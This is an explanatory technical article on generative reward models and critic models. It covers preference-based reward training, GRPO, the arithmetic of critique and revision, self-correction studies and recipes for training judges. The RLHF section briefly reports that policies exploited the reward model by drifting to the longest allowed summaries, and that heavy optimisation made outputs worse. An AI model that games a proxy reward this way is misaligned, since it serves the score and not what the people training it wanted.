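# Generative reward models and critic models: how each is trained, used in reinforcement learning and supervised by people

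## What a generative reward model and a critic each produce

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of an answer and ends with a score or a preference. A critic model also writes an assessment, but its purpose is to help a person or another model fix the answer. Engineers use both in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model tries answers and an algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Both developed from older reward models that output only a number.

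### Reward models and human comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every answer. For a maths problem with a known solution, a short program can compute the score. Nobody can write such a program to measure how good a summary or a piece of advice is, and people cannot grade every answer that a training run produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people therefore grade a sample of answers, and a model learns to predict their grades.

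OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes the procedure. The researchers first trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. They hired about 80 contractors, who read two summaries of a post at a time and picked the better one. The researchers used those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give a number to any pair of post and summary. They then ran a million episodes of reinforcement learning. In each one, the summarising model, usually called the policy at this stage, wrote a summary, the reward model scored it, and the algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

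The standard way to turn picks into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, it assumes that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Scores of 2 and 1 imply that people prefer the first answer about 73% of the time, and so do scores of 7 and 6, because only the difference between the scores matters. A Bradley–Terry score of 7 therefore has meaning only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

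Training minimises the loss

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the recorded comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer that the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. As Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, describe the usual design, the reward model is a copy of the language model with one extra linear layer on top, which outputs the number. This is a scalar reward model.

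In the last stage, the policy maximises the score minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen earlier copy. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human preference. The OpenAI researchers gradually weakened the penalty and found that heavy optimisation eventually made the summaries worse. The labelers also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies converged on the longest length allowed. An engineer who sees only the score can't detect that this is happening.

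### One buggy answer, three evaluators

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, print a sample from MBPP+, a benchmark of basic programming tasks. The task is to write a Python function that checks whether every odd index of a list contains an odd number. The faulty answer behaves like this:

```python
def odd_position(nums):
    return all(nums[i] % 2 == i % 2 for i in range(len(nums)))
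```

The function is too strict because it also requires even numbers at the even indices. In the list `[5, 1, 4, 3]`, indices 1 and 3 hold the odd numbers 1 and 3, so the function should return `True`. It returns `False` because index 0 holds 5, which is odd.

A scalar reward model reads the task and the code and outputs a number, such as −0.8. (This number and the judge's text in the next paragraph are made up, but the critique after that is real.) The score may be useful if correct functions score higher, but nobody can tell whether it reflects the bug, the lack of comments, or the brevity of the code.

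A generative reward model, or judge for short, might write: "The task concerns only the odd indices. This function also rejects lists with an odd number at an even index, so it fails on valid input. Score: 2 out of 10." A program extracts the 2 and uses it as the reward. Many judges compare two answers instead. In a sample from Mahan and colleagues, the judge is given two replies to a request for two ocean animals, writes that one reply names three, and picks the other. Its output ends with "A", the only part the training program needs.

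The critic that Xie and colleagues trained produced three parts for the odd-index function. Its analysis was that the code matches the parity of each number to the parity of its index, which is not what the task requires. Its suggestions were to test directly whether the number at each odd index is odd, and to use a simpler loop or list comprehension. Its overall judgment was "Incorrect". The critique contains no corrected code, since the prompt forbids direct solutions. Somebody still has to write the new line:

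```python
    return all(nums[i] % 2 == 1 for i in range(1, len(nums), 2))
```

### What the text is for, and who revises

The judge and the critic both found the bug, explained it and ended with a verdict, but they differ in how their text is used. A judge's text supports the verdict, and the program can discard that text once it has the verdict, whereas a critic's text is the product because the next answer depends on it.

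Readers cannot tell from the format of a model's output whether it is a generative reward model or a critic, and the field's terminology adds to the confusion. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls the reasons that a judge writes before its "outcome" a "critique". Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, classify judges that write text as "critique-based" models and distinguish them from "probability-based" models, which write no reasons. A probability-based model reads a question such as "Is the answer correct?", and the probability it gives to the word "Yes" is the reward.

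Writing out reasons can make a judge's verdict more accurate. Mahan and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, without training it as a judge, by asking it which of two answers people had preferred. On one set of general instructions, it was right 52.25% of the time when it gave only its choice, barely better than chance, and 67.75% of the time when it reasoned in writing first. This is a good argument for letting judges write reasons, but the reasons are still useful only insofar as they improve the verdict.

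A critic needs to give useful feedback as well as a correct verdict. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that critics trained only to imitate examples could make accurate judgments with superficial reasoning, and could point out errors without giving usable advice on fixing them. Xie and colleagues distinguish discrimination, which is the ability to tell better answers from worse ones, from the ability to critique. They describe the latter by the probability that a wrong answer becomes right after revision and the probability that a right answer stays right. A revision that makes a correct answer wrong is a regression. A judge's output can lead to improvements or regressions only if someone uses it to revise the answer.

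The policy usually revises its own answer. In Xie and colleagues' set-up, the model that wrote the code receives the critique as the next user message and writes a new version. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses the same sequence of first answer, critique and second answer. A team can instead use a separate editor model, which takes an answer and feedback and returns a revised answer. The policy then doesn't need to be good at using feedback, but the team has to train and run another model.

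The critic can also rewrite the answer itself. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to output a score, a reason, a suggestion and a refined answer for one criterion at a time. They report that the rewrites improved 73.17% of answers and left 93.28% no worse, but GPT-5 both graded the rewrites and wrote the examples the model learned to imitate, so it may favour its own style. A good rewrite may also come from the critic's skill at the task and owe little to its suggestion, whereas a critic that advises another model has to put the useful part into words.

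### Sorting methods by discrimination, refinement and supervision

In an appendix, Xie and colleagues compare eight methods. One is the standard scalar reward model. SynRM is a scalar model that reads a critique before it scores. CLoud and Critic-RM write a critique and then output a score. UltraCM, Shepherd, CriticGPT and CTRL, which is Xie and colleagues' own method, are critics. In the table below, "discrimination" means that the method is used to tell good answers from bad, "refinement" that its output is used to improve answers, and "critique supervision" that its training used ready-made critiques.

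| Method | Input | Output | Discrimination | Refinement | Critique supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | prompt, answer | score | yes | no | no |
| SynRM | prompt, answer, critique | score | yes | no | yes |
| UltraCM | prompt, answer | critique | no | yes | yes |
| Shepherd | prompt, answer | critique | no | yes | yes |
| CriticGPT | prompt, answer | critique | no | yes | yes |
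| CLoud | prompt, answer | critique, score | yes | no | yes |
| Critic-RM | prompt, answer | critique, score | yes | no | no |
| CTRL | prompt, answer | critique | yes | yes | no |

The comparison is a useful overview, but its categories are less clear-cut than they look, and it favors CTRL, the only row with a "yes" for both abilities and a "no" for supervision.

A "yes" in the last column can refer to critiques written by language models. SynRM, from *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), used only such critiques, produced "without human labour". (Xie and colleagues describe SynRM in their text as lacking critique supervision, but their table credits it with some.) Models marked "no" can still depend on human work. Critic-RM, from Yu, Chen and colleagues' *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (2024), generates its own critiques but needs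 a record of human preferences to learn to predict them. CTRL needs no written critiques because it has unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected one. The tests came with 18,820 problems from competitive programming sites.

CriticGPT and CTRL both output only a critique, but CTRL gets a "yes" in the discrimination column because its critiques end with "Correct" or "Incorrect". Xie and colleagues tested it as a generative reward model by counting those verdicts, and any critic that ends with a verdict could be tested the same way. *DeepCritic* (2025) describes a critic whose verdicts are used to choose among sampled answers and whose critiques guide the refinement of those answers.

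Generative reward models, like critics, can help a model refine its answers. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that the text they write can include suggestions for improvement. *ToolRM* (2025) tested this with a generative reward model of the same name, built for tool use, meaning answers that call outside functions. A small model produced a function call, ToolRM criticised it, and the small model edited its own call. Accuracy was 11.4 points higher than with no critique. Most of that gain did not depend on ToolRM's training, since the same model before training raised accuracy by about 9.4 points in the same role.

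The table shows what each team built its model to do, which is a poor guide to what else the model can do.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A training algorithm uses scores and verdicts to update a model. Whether the model is a policy, a judge or a critic, that algorithm is now often Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning.

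A reward of 1 is hard to interpret by itself, since nearly every answer to an easy question earns it. GRPO therefore needs the advantage, which is how much better an output did than expected. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a learned value network. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, counts that network as a fourth large model beside the policy, its frozen copy and the reward model. According to *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO drops the value network because it is typically about as large as the policy and has to estimate a value at every token, although the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

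GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same question instead, scores each of them, and takes the group's average as the expectation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a model writes four programs for one problem and only the first passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The first program gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. Every token in a program receives that program's advantage, so the update makes the first program's tokens more likely and the other programs' tokens less likely.

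If all four had passed, or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of eight contains no success about 92% of the time. A group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, contains none about 53% of the time.

To keep the update small, GRPO clips each token's probability ratio and subtracts a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. The ratio $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. GRPO maximises the smaller of $\rho A_i$ and $\text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i$, so moving $\rho$ outside the clipping range doesn't increase this term.

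Engineers can train a judge by sampling several judgments of the same answers and rewarding those whose verdict matches a known label. They can train a critic in a similar way, by sampling several critiques of one answer, having the policy revise the answer once from each critique, and rewarding each critique based on the result of its revision.

In reinforcement learning, "critic" also means the value network, which is why *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as "eliminating the critic model". The value network produces numerical estimates during training and never writes feedback, so a team can use GRPO, which has no value network, to train a critic that writes feedback.

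### What people supply

Human judgment can enter these pipelines in at least five forms, which differ considerably in cost and in how easily a machine can supply them instead.

- Preference labels record which of two answers a person prefers. They are quick to give, and they carry no reasons. A language model can supply them instead, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Mahan and colleagues cite a finding that strong models agree with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as experts agree with each other, but they also warn that such labels may not align well with human judgments.

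- Written critiques give a person's reasons in words. They take longer to write than a preference label and can train judges as well as critics: *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for generative reward models, draws on written human feedback from a dataset named HelpSteer3.

- Edits are answers that a person has changed for the better. OpenAI's summarisation researchers listed them in 2020, along with demonstrations and explanations, as feedback worth trying beyond comparisons. An edit shows what a successful revision looks like, which a preference label cannot do.

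- Written principles are rules for good answers, sometimes under the name of a constitution. People write them once, and a language model applies them to as many answers as the training needs. In the best-known case this replaced human labels for harmlessness. Someone still had to decide what the principles were.

- Tests and answer keys let a program check an answer, and the resulting reward is a verifiable reward. Because the checking is automatic, the human work is easy to overlook, but people wrote many of these problems and their solutions in the first place. The same holds one step further on. *DeepCritic* can do without human labels for each step of a solution by estimating correctness automatically from sampled continuations, and such estimates usually rest on how often the continuations reach a known final answer.

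One project can combine several of these. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes how trainers helped build CriticGPT, a critic of computer code. They inserted bugs into code by hand, then wrote example feedback as if they had just caught the bugs. They also compared several critiques of the altered code. Those comparisons are ordinary preference labels, but unusually well informed, because the trainers knew exactly where the bug was.

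## Deciding whether a score is enough or a critique is needed

A team that wants better answers from a policy can sample several answers and have a judge pick one, or have a critic comment on one answer and the policy revise it. Which works better depends on a few rates that the team can estimate before training anything. Xie and colleagues identify these rates using a simple model of repeated revision.

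### The arithmetic of repeated revision

The model tracks only whether the current answer is right. It needs the chance $p_0$ that the first answer is right, the chance $k$ that a right answer stays right after a critique and a revision, and the chance $f$ that a wrong answer gets fixed. After each round,

$$p_{n+1} = k\,p_n + f\,(1-p_n)$$

Xie and colleagues start their simulation with 10% of answers correct. Their strong critic keeps 90% of right answers and fixes 30% of wrong ones, so accuracy after the first round is $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.90 = 36\%$. It rises to 51.6% after the second round and 61% after the third. Their weak critic keeps 70% of right answers and fixes 15% of wrong ones, and accuracy reaches only 29% after three rounds.

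Accuracy stops changing when a round breaks as many right answers as it fixes wrong ones. At that level, $L$, we have $(1-k)L = f(1-L)$, and therefore

$$L = \frac{f}{(1-k)+f}, \qquad p_n = L + (k-f)^n\,(p_0 - L)$$

The limit is $0.3/0.4 = 75\%$ for the strong critic and $0.15/0.45 = 33\%$ for the weak one. Subtracting $L$ from both sides of the recurrence gives the second formula. With the strong critic, each round closes 40% of the remaining distance to the limit.

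The limit $L$ doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so a critic can make a policy that starts above it worse. A policy that is right half the time drops to 42.5% after one round with the weak critic and keeps falling towards 33% with more rounds. Even the strong critic would lower a policy's accuracy from 90% to 84% in one round. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore revises only when the starting accuracy is below the limit, give or take a margin for error.

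### Sampling many answers and selecting one

Now suppose a judge accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones from the same policy, which is right 10% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 7 of the 10 right ones and 18 of the 90 wrong ones. Only 7 of the 25 accepted answers, or 28%, are right.

Drawing more answers doesn't change that 28% share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for how often a system succeeds if it submits a random accepted answer, or nothing when the judge rejects them all. With these numbers, the chance of success with $N$ answers is $0.28\,(1-0.75^N)$. Sixteen answers include at least one right answer 81% of the time, but the system submits a right one less than 28% of the time. To match the strong critic's limit of 75%, the judge would have to accept no more than about 2.6% of wrong answers.

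A better policy changes the picture completely. If half of the answers are right, 78% of those the same judge accepts are right.

The ceiling also assumes that the judge only accepts or rejects each answer. If a system instead submits the highest-scoring answer, its accuracy depends on how often top-scoring answers are right, which can be higor lower than the average for accepted answers. Iyengar tested choosing answers by a combined score. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the chosen answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, which was lower than with a single call to a judge.

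### The critic's verdict as a stopping rule

Xie and colleagues' loop of critique and revision stops as soon as the critic's verdict is "Correct". This prevents needless revision of right answers, but it also leaves any wrong answer that the critic marks "Correct" unrevised.

To see the effect, give the critic the judge's 70% and 20% acceptance rates, and assume that $k$ and $f$ apply to every answer it sends back. Let $R$ be the chance that the loop ends with a right answer when the current one is right, and $W$ the same chance when it is wrong:

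$$R = 0.7 + 0.3\,[kR + (1-k)W], \qquad W = 0.8\,[fR + (1-f)W]$$

For the strong critic, $R$ is 98% and $W$ is 53.5%, so a policy that starts at 10% ends at 58% after an average of 1.9 revisions. Two revisions without the rule give 51.6%. But a loop that never stopped would eventually reach 75%, because later rounds would fix some of the wrong answers that the rule leaves unrevised.

With the weak critic, the rule raises final accuracy from 33% to 40%. A policy that starts at 50% now ends at 64% instead of falling to 33%. The verdict therefore helps most when revisions do a lot of damage.

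*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an accuracy limit of 100% for a system that has a perfect verdict, such as the result of a complete set of tests it can run while answering. A score can also guard against bad revisions. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), accepting a revision only if its score rose worked better than always accepting it, for both models tested, after one round.

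### Where the assumptions fail

The model treats $k$ and $f$ as constant. Yang and colleagues measured the rates in one round, used them to predict five rounds, and found a close match across a range of models and datasets. Wang and colleagues predicted final accuracy on five maths benchmarks with an average error of 2.88%. In both studies the models revised their own work without a separate critic, so the results only indirectly support using the model with a critic.

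*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) graded answers to 1,000 problems in law, maths, the humanities and other fields against checklists, and the rates changed a great deal between revisions. It reports that in its first revision DeepSeek-R1 spoiled about 6% of what was right, and in its second about 43%. Averages can also mislead when some wrong answers are easier to fix than others. If the policy can easily fix half of the wrong answers but cannot fix the rest, the first round fixes that half and every later round fixes none.

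Results with a separate critic are less smooth than the formula suggests. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), only 2 of 11 critic-policy pairings went four rounds without a drop in accuracy. The paper attributes the drops to critics that fault correct steps, errors that build up as the policy rewrites its answers, and feedback that becomes vague once an answer is nearly right. Some of the variation is probably noise, since the most volatile results came from a small competition set on which one problem is worth 3.3 points.

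Assuming that judges make independent errors is worse. Asking more judges may not get a team past the 28% ceiling, because Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls on that benchmark raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine calls instead of one added 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

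Policies repeat their mistakes too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a right answer for 96% of them, but the real figure was 61%. For problems that a policy almost never solves, more samples are nearly useless, and outside advice is more likely to help.

A critique helps only if the policy can carry out its advice. Before training their critic, Xie and colleagues paired critics and policies of three sizes and showed the critics test results. A 32-billion-parameter critic increased the number of problems solved by 50% for a policy of its own size, but reduced it by 11% for a 7-billion-parameter policy. These figures are rough, because the percentages move in steps of about ten, which suggests that each policy initially solved only around ten problems. Lee and colleagues told policies exactly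 which checklist items they had missed. After four revisions, Claude Opus 4.1 met every item on 98.4% of problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 30.1%.

A weak policy may benefit from the verdict alone. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models were told only whether their first answer was correct. They kept 97–99.9% of their correct answers, and their accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided reflection. The weaker models gained mainly by keeping correct answers and remained poor at fixing wrong ones.

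### Can the policy criticise itself?

A policy can critique its own answers, which avoids the need for a separate critic. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer, review their answer and answer again, with no outside help. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on grade-school maths, and to 89.0% after a second round. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Both models improved when the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop once an answer was correct. The researchers concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

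The title's claim no longer holds as a general rule. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that unaided self-correction improved the pooled results of five models on every benchmark tested. The gains were largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0% on these, and only 2.1% of all puzzles went from right to wrong. It kept about 94% of its right answers and fixed about 50% of its wrong ones, which implies a limit of 89% under the revision model. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Its limit was about 34%, slightly below its starting accuracy of 35%.

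Newer models still have trouble when checking is hard. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests the judgment calls that a lead scientist makes in a research project. Five models reviewed their own answers twice. The first review repaired 422 errors and introduced 302, and the second repaired 264 and introduced 305. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0%, then fell to 42.3%. In *SIRIS* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if errors in a simulator matter to a decision, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 correct ones wrong, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong.

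Later results support Huang and colleagues' explanation better than their headline claim. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 29.5% to 31.3% over five turns by itself, but reached 75.8% when it could see the grading checklist, so it could make the changes once it knew what to look for. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) traces most of the apparent improvement in models of up to 12 billion parameters to answers that the grading program could not read the first time, rather than to corrections.

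### What each option costs

A scalar reward model scores an answer in one forward pass, which takes little compute compared with generating the answer. A reasoned verdict takes more because the model has to generate a new text. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) calculates that $S$ answers with $V$ verdicts each take as much compute as $S(1+\lambda V)$ answers alone, where $\lambda$ is the length of a verdict relative to an answer. The paper's trained judge had a $\lambda$ of 2, so eight answers with one verdict each took as much compute as 24 answers alone. Revision takes one model call for the first answer and two more for each round, one for the critique and one for the new answer.

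The table compares these options with seven or eight generated texts each. It uses Xie and colleagues' rates throughout, with the same 70% and 20% acceptance rates for the scalar model and the judge, and leaves out the stopping rule.

| Method | Texts generated | Final accuracy, policy starts at 10% | Final accuracy, policy starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 answers, each scored in one pass | 7 | 24% | 77% |
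| 4 answers, each with a reasoned verdict | 8 | 19% | 71% |
| 3 rounds with the weak critic | 7 | 29% | 36% |
| 3 rounds with the strong critic | 7 | 61% | 70% |

The strong critic does much better than plain scoring when the policy is usually wrong, but worse when the policy is right half the time. The table understates the case for a reasoned verdict because it leaves out the reason to use one, which is that it should be more accurate than a score. The table also leaves out waiting time. A system can sample and score answers in parallel, but each revision has to wait for the one before.

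Majority voting, which submits the most common answer and needs no judge, is hard to beat. Singhi and colleagues' judge needed 8 times as much computation to match it on maths problems, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8 points. Huang and colleagues found that, with nine responses, voting scored 88.2% and having the models debate one another scored 83.0%. Voting only works if answers can match exactly, so it can't be used to choose between essays.

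### Choosing between them

A score is enough whenever the task is only to rank. GRPO needs only a number for each output, as does a team that filters training data or picks the best of several drafts. A critique would take extra compute in these cases, and nobody would read it. Scores also suit a policy that is often right already, provided the judge doesn't make the same mistake on all of its wrong answers. Reasoned verdicts make sense when a scalar model misranks answers that a judge ranks correctly, and when there are few enough answers that generating the extra text is practical.

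A critique is worth producing when the policy rarely succeeds alone but can use feedback, and when the critic can detect something the policy missed. It also makes sense if a person will read the feedback. The critic should give a verdict as well, especially if the policy already performs well and following a critique could make its answers worse.

A team can settle most of this by running one round of critique and revision on a few hundred prompts, labeling each answer right or wrong before and after, and computing $k$, $f$ and $L$. With the same labels, it can measure how many right and wrong answers a judge accepts. Unit tests or an answer key can supply the labels, but for open-ended work people have to grade both versions of every answer. If $L$ is close to the policy's starting accuracy, the critic isn't ready, and the team should spend its budget on more samples or a better judge.

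## Training a generative reward model from preference labels

Any language model that follows instructions can act as a judge when prompted, and training on preference labels makes it more accurate. In tests by Mahan and colleagues, this training raised Llama 3.1's agreement with the recorded preferences from about 68% to 73–74%.

A generative reward model is trained on the same preference labels as a scalar reward model. Its output is different, so the team has to make extra choices about format and objective.

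### Pairs of answers, or one answer at a time

Each training example contains a prompt $x$, two answers, and a label for the better one. A pairwise judge reads both answers and outputs which one is better. The answers should appear in random order, because if the better one always comes first, the model can learn to output "A" for the first answer regardless of their content.

A single-answer judge scores one answer at a time. It can learn from the same preference pairs, since training only has to push the preferred answer's score above the other's. Human scores for individual answers would be more direct training data, but Hu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *CE-RM* that such scores need careful annotation and cost more, and that nearly all public preference data comes in pairs.

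Whether the judge compares answers in pairs or scores them one at a time matters most when it will supply rewards for GRPO. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 judgments, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, and a rating system such as Elo must then convert the wins into scores. Scoring each answer on its own takes 16 judgments.

Seeing both answers gives a judge more information, but doesn't always make it more accurate. Hu and colleagues list results in both formats for J1, a 2025 judge trained with reinforcement learning on 22,000 examples. On PPE Correctness, a test built from problems with checkable answers, the 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 72.9% with pairs and 65.0% with single answers. On JudgeBench, which also tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer, it scored 60.0% in both formats. The 8-billion-parameter version did much better on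 JudgeBench with single answers (57.7%) than with pairs (42.0%).

### A bare verdict, or reasons first

The simplest pairwise judge writes one letter. The prompt asks for "A" or "B", and the probabilities that the model $\pi$ gives to those two tokens yield the preference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi(\text{A} \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi(\text{A} \mid x, y_1, y_2) + \pi(\text{B} \mid x, y_1, y_2)}$$

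Training is ordinary next-token prediction on the correct letter $I$:

$$L_{\text{verdict}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2)\big]$$

Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this formula doesn't assume that each answer has a score of its own. Reinforcement learning still needs a number, and Mahan and colleagues get one by comparing the policy's answer with a fixed reference answer and running the Bradley–Terry formula backwards:

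$$r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\text{ref}}) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

An answer with a 75% chance of beating the reference earns $\log 3$, or about 1.10.

A judge that reasons first writes some text $z$ and then the letter. The preference is now an average over all the reasons it might have written:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_1, y_2)}\big[\pi(\text{A} \mid x, y_1, y_2, z)\big]$$

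Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the team samples several judgments and uses the share of votes for each answer. (A unanimous vote makes the reward above infinite, so the program needs a cap.) The supervised loss covers both the reasons and the letter:

$$L_{\text{reasons}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(z \mid x, y_1, y_2) + \log \pi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2, z)\big]$$

Preference labels supply $I$ but not $z$. Much of the difference between the recipes below lies in where they get the reasons.

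Having a judge give reasons adds little accuracy when the test data resembles the training data. Mahan and colleagues trained judges on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. On held-out pairs from the same set, the scalar model, the bare-verdict judge and their best reasoning judge all scored about 73–74%. On RewardBench, a standard test with 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, the bare-verdict judge scored 78.9% and the reasoning judge 81.9%.

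The gap was much wider after training on UltraInteract, which covers maths, code and logic. On RewardBench's reasoning problems, the scalar model did worse than chance, the bare-verdict judge got 70.8%, and the reasoning judge got 87.2%. An untrained judge got 76.6%, so training without reasons made the model worse at problems unlike its training data. The scalar model still led on held-out UltraInteract pairs, by about 94% to 90.2%, so a team whose prompts will always resemble its labelled data has little need for written reasons.

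### Letting the judge write its own reasons

The recipes in Mahan and colleagues' October 2024 paper adapt an earlier method called the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR). The judge reads a training pair and writes out reasoning and a verdict. If the verdict matches the label, the program keeps the text as a training example. The researchers split their data into thirds and ran one round on each, always sampling from the latest version of the judge.

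Plain supervised training on the kept texts, called STaR-SFT, left the judge's score on UltraFeedback about the same as before training, at 67.4%. A likely explanation is that the filter removes every judgment the model got wrong, so the judge trains only on judgments it could already make.

The researchers tried two ways of using the failures. One was to tell a model which answer was preferred and ask it to explain why. Training on these explanations raised accuracy on UltraFeedback to 73.2%, but accuracy on RewardBench fell from 75.8% to 69.5% over the three rounds. The contrast was sharper with UltraInteract, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 90.8% on the training distribution but fell from 68.6% to 58.2% on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect the cause is a mismatch between these explanations and the reasons the judge writes when it isn't told which answer was preferred.

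The other way was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of texts, one good and one bad. Here the good text $j_w$ is a judgment that ended in the right verdict and the bad text $j_l$ is one that ended in the wrong verdict:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(j_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(j_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}\right)\right]$$

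The loss falls as the judge assigns more probability to the good judgment, and less to the bad one, than a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. This version, STaR-DPO, is the reasoning judge in the comparisons above and was the only one of the three to improve clearly on both UltraFeedback and RewardBench.

Training a judge on a stronger model's reasons worked less well than training it on its own reasons. A judge trained only on GPT-4's reasons scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback, below the untrained model. When GPT-4 supplied the reasons for only the first round and the judge wrote its own for the next two, accuracy was 71.7%.

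The labels in UltraFeedback came from AI, so the 73–74% measures agreement with another model's preferences, and only indirectly with people's. Mahan and colleagues nevertheless describe aligning the judge with user choices.

### Writing a critique and then a number

A judge can also write in words and score in numbers. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, built a model named CLoud with two output layers. The usual language layer writes a critique $c$ of one answer, and a second layer reads the prompt, the answer and the critique and outputs a score. The training loss adds the two tasks together:

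$$L_{\text{CLoud}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, c_w) - r(x, y_l, c_l)\big)\big] + \lambda L_{\text{critique}}$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss used for scalar reward models, except that the scores depend on the critiques. The second is the next-token prediction loss on the critiques, weighted by $\lambda$.

CLoud first learns to imitate critiques by Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model. It then writes its own critiques of all the training answers, and these replace the larger model's for the rest of training. On RewardBench, CLoud beat a plain scalar model by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 at 70 billion. Without the replacement step, accuracy dropped by 5.60 and 3.03 points, which would put the smaller CLoud about a point below the scalar model. Like the GPT-4 result, this suggests that a judge should train on reasons it wrote itself, since it will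 rely on its own reasons in use.

Llama-3.1-405B, rather than people, chose the better answer in each of CLoud's training pairs, and it also wrote the critiques. The same model judged the ArenaHard test, where picking the best of 16 answers with CLoud instead of the scalar model raised the win rate by 1.84 points at the smaller size and 0.89 at the larger. Some of that small gain may only reflect that CLoud had learned the judge's preferences.

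Critic-RM, which Yu and colleagues published in November 2024, doesn't use a stronger model as a teacher. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each answer in a pair, each with a score from 1 to 10. If the answer that people preferred doesn't get the higher average score, the method discards the pair. The same model then either summarises the surviving critiques or grades them and keeps the best two. The first full pass of training covers only critique writing. During the second, the weight shifts gradually from critique writing to scoring, because reward models tend to overfit when they see the same comparisons repeatedly.

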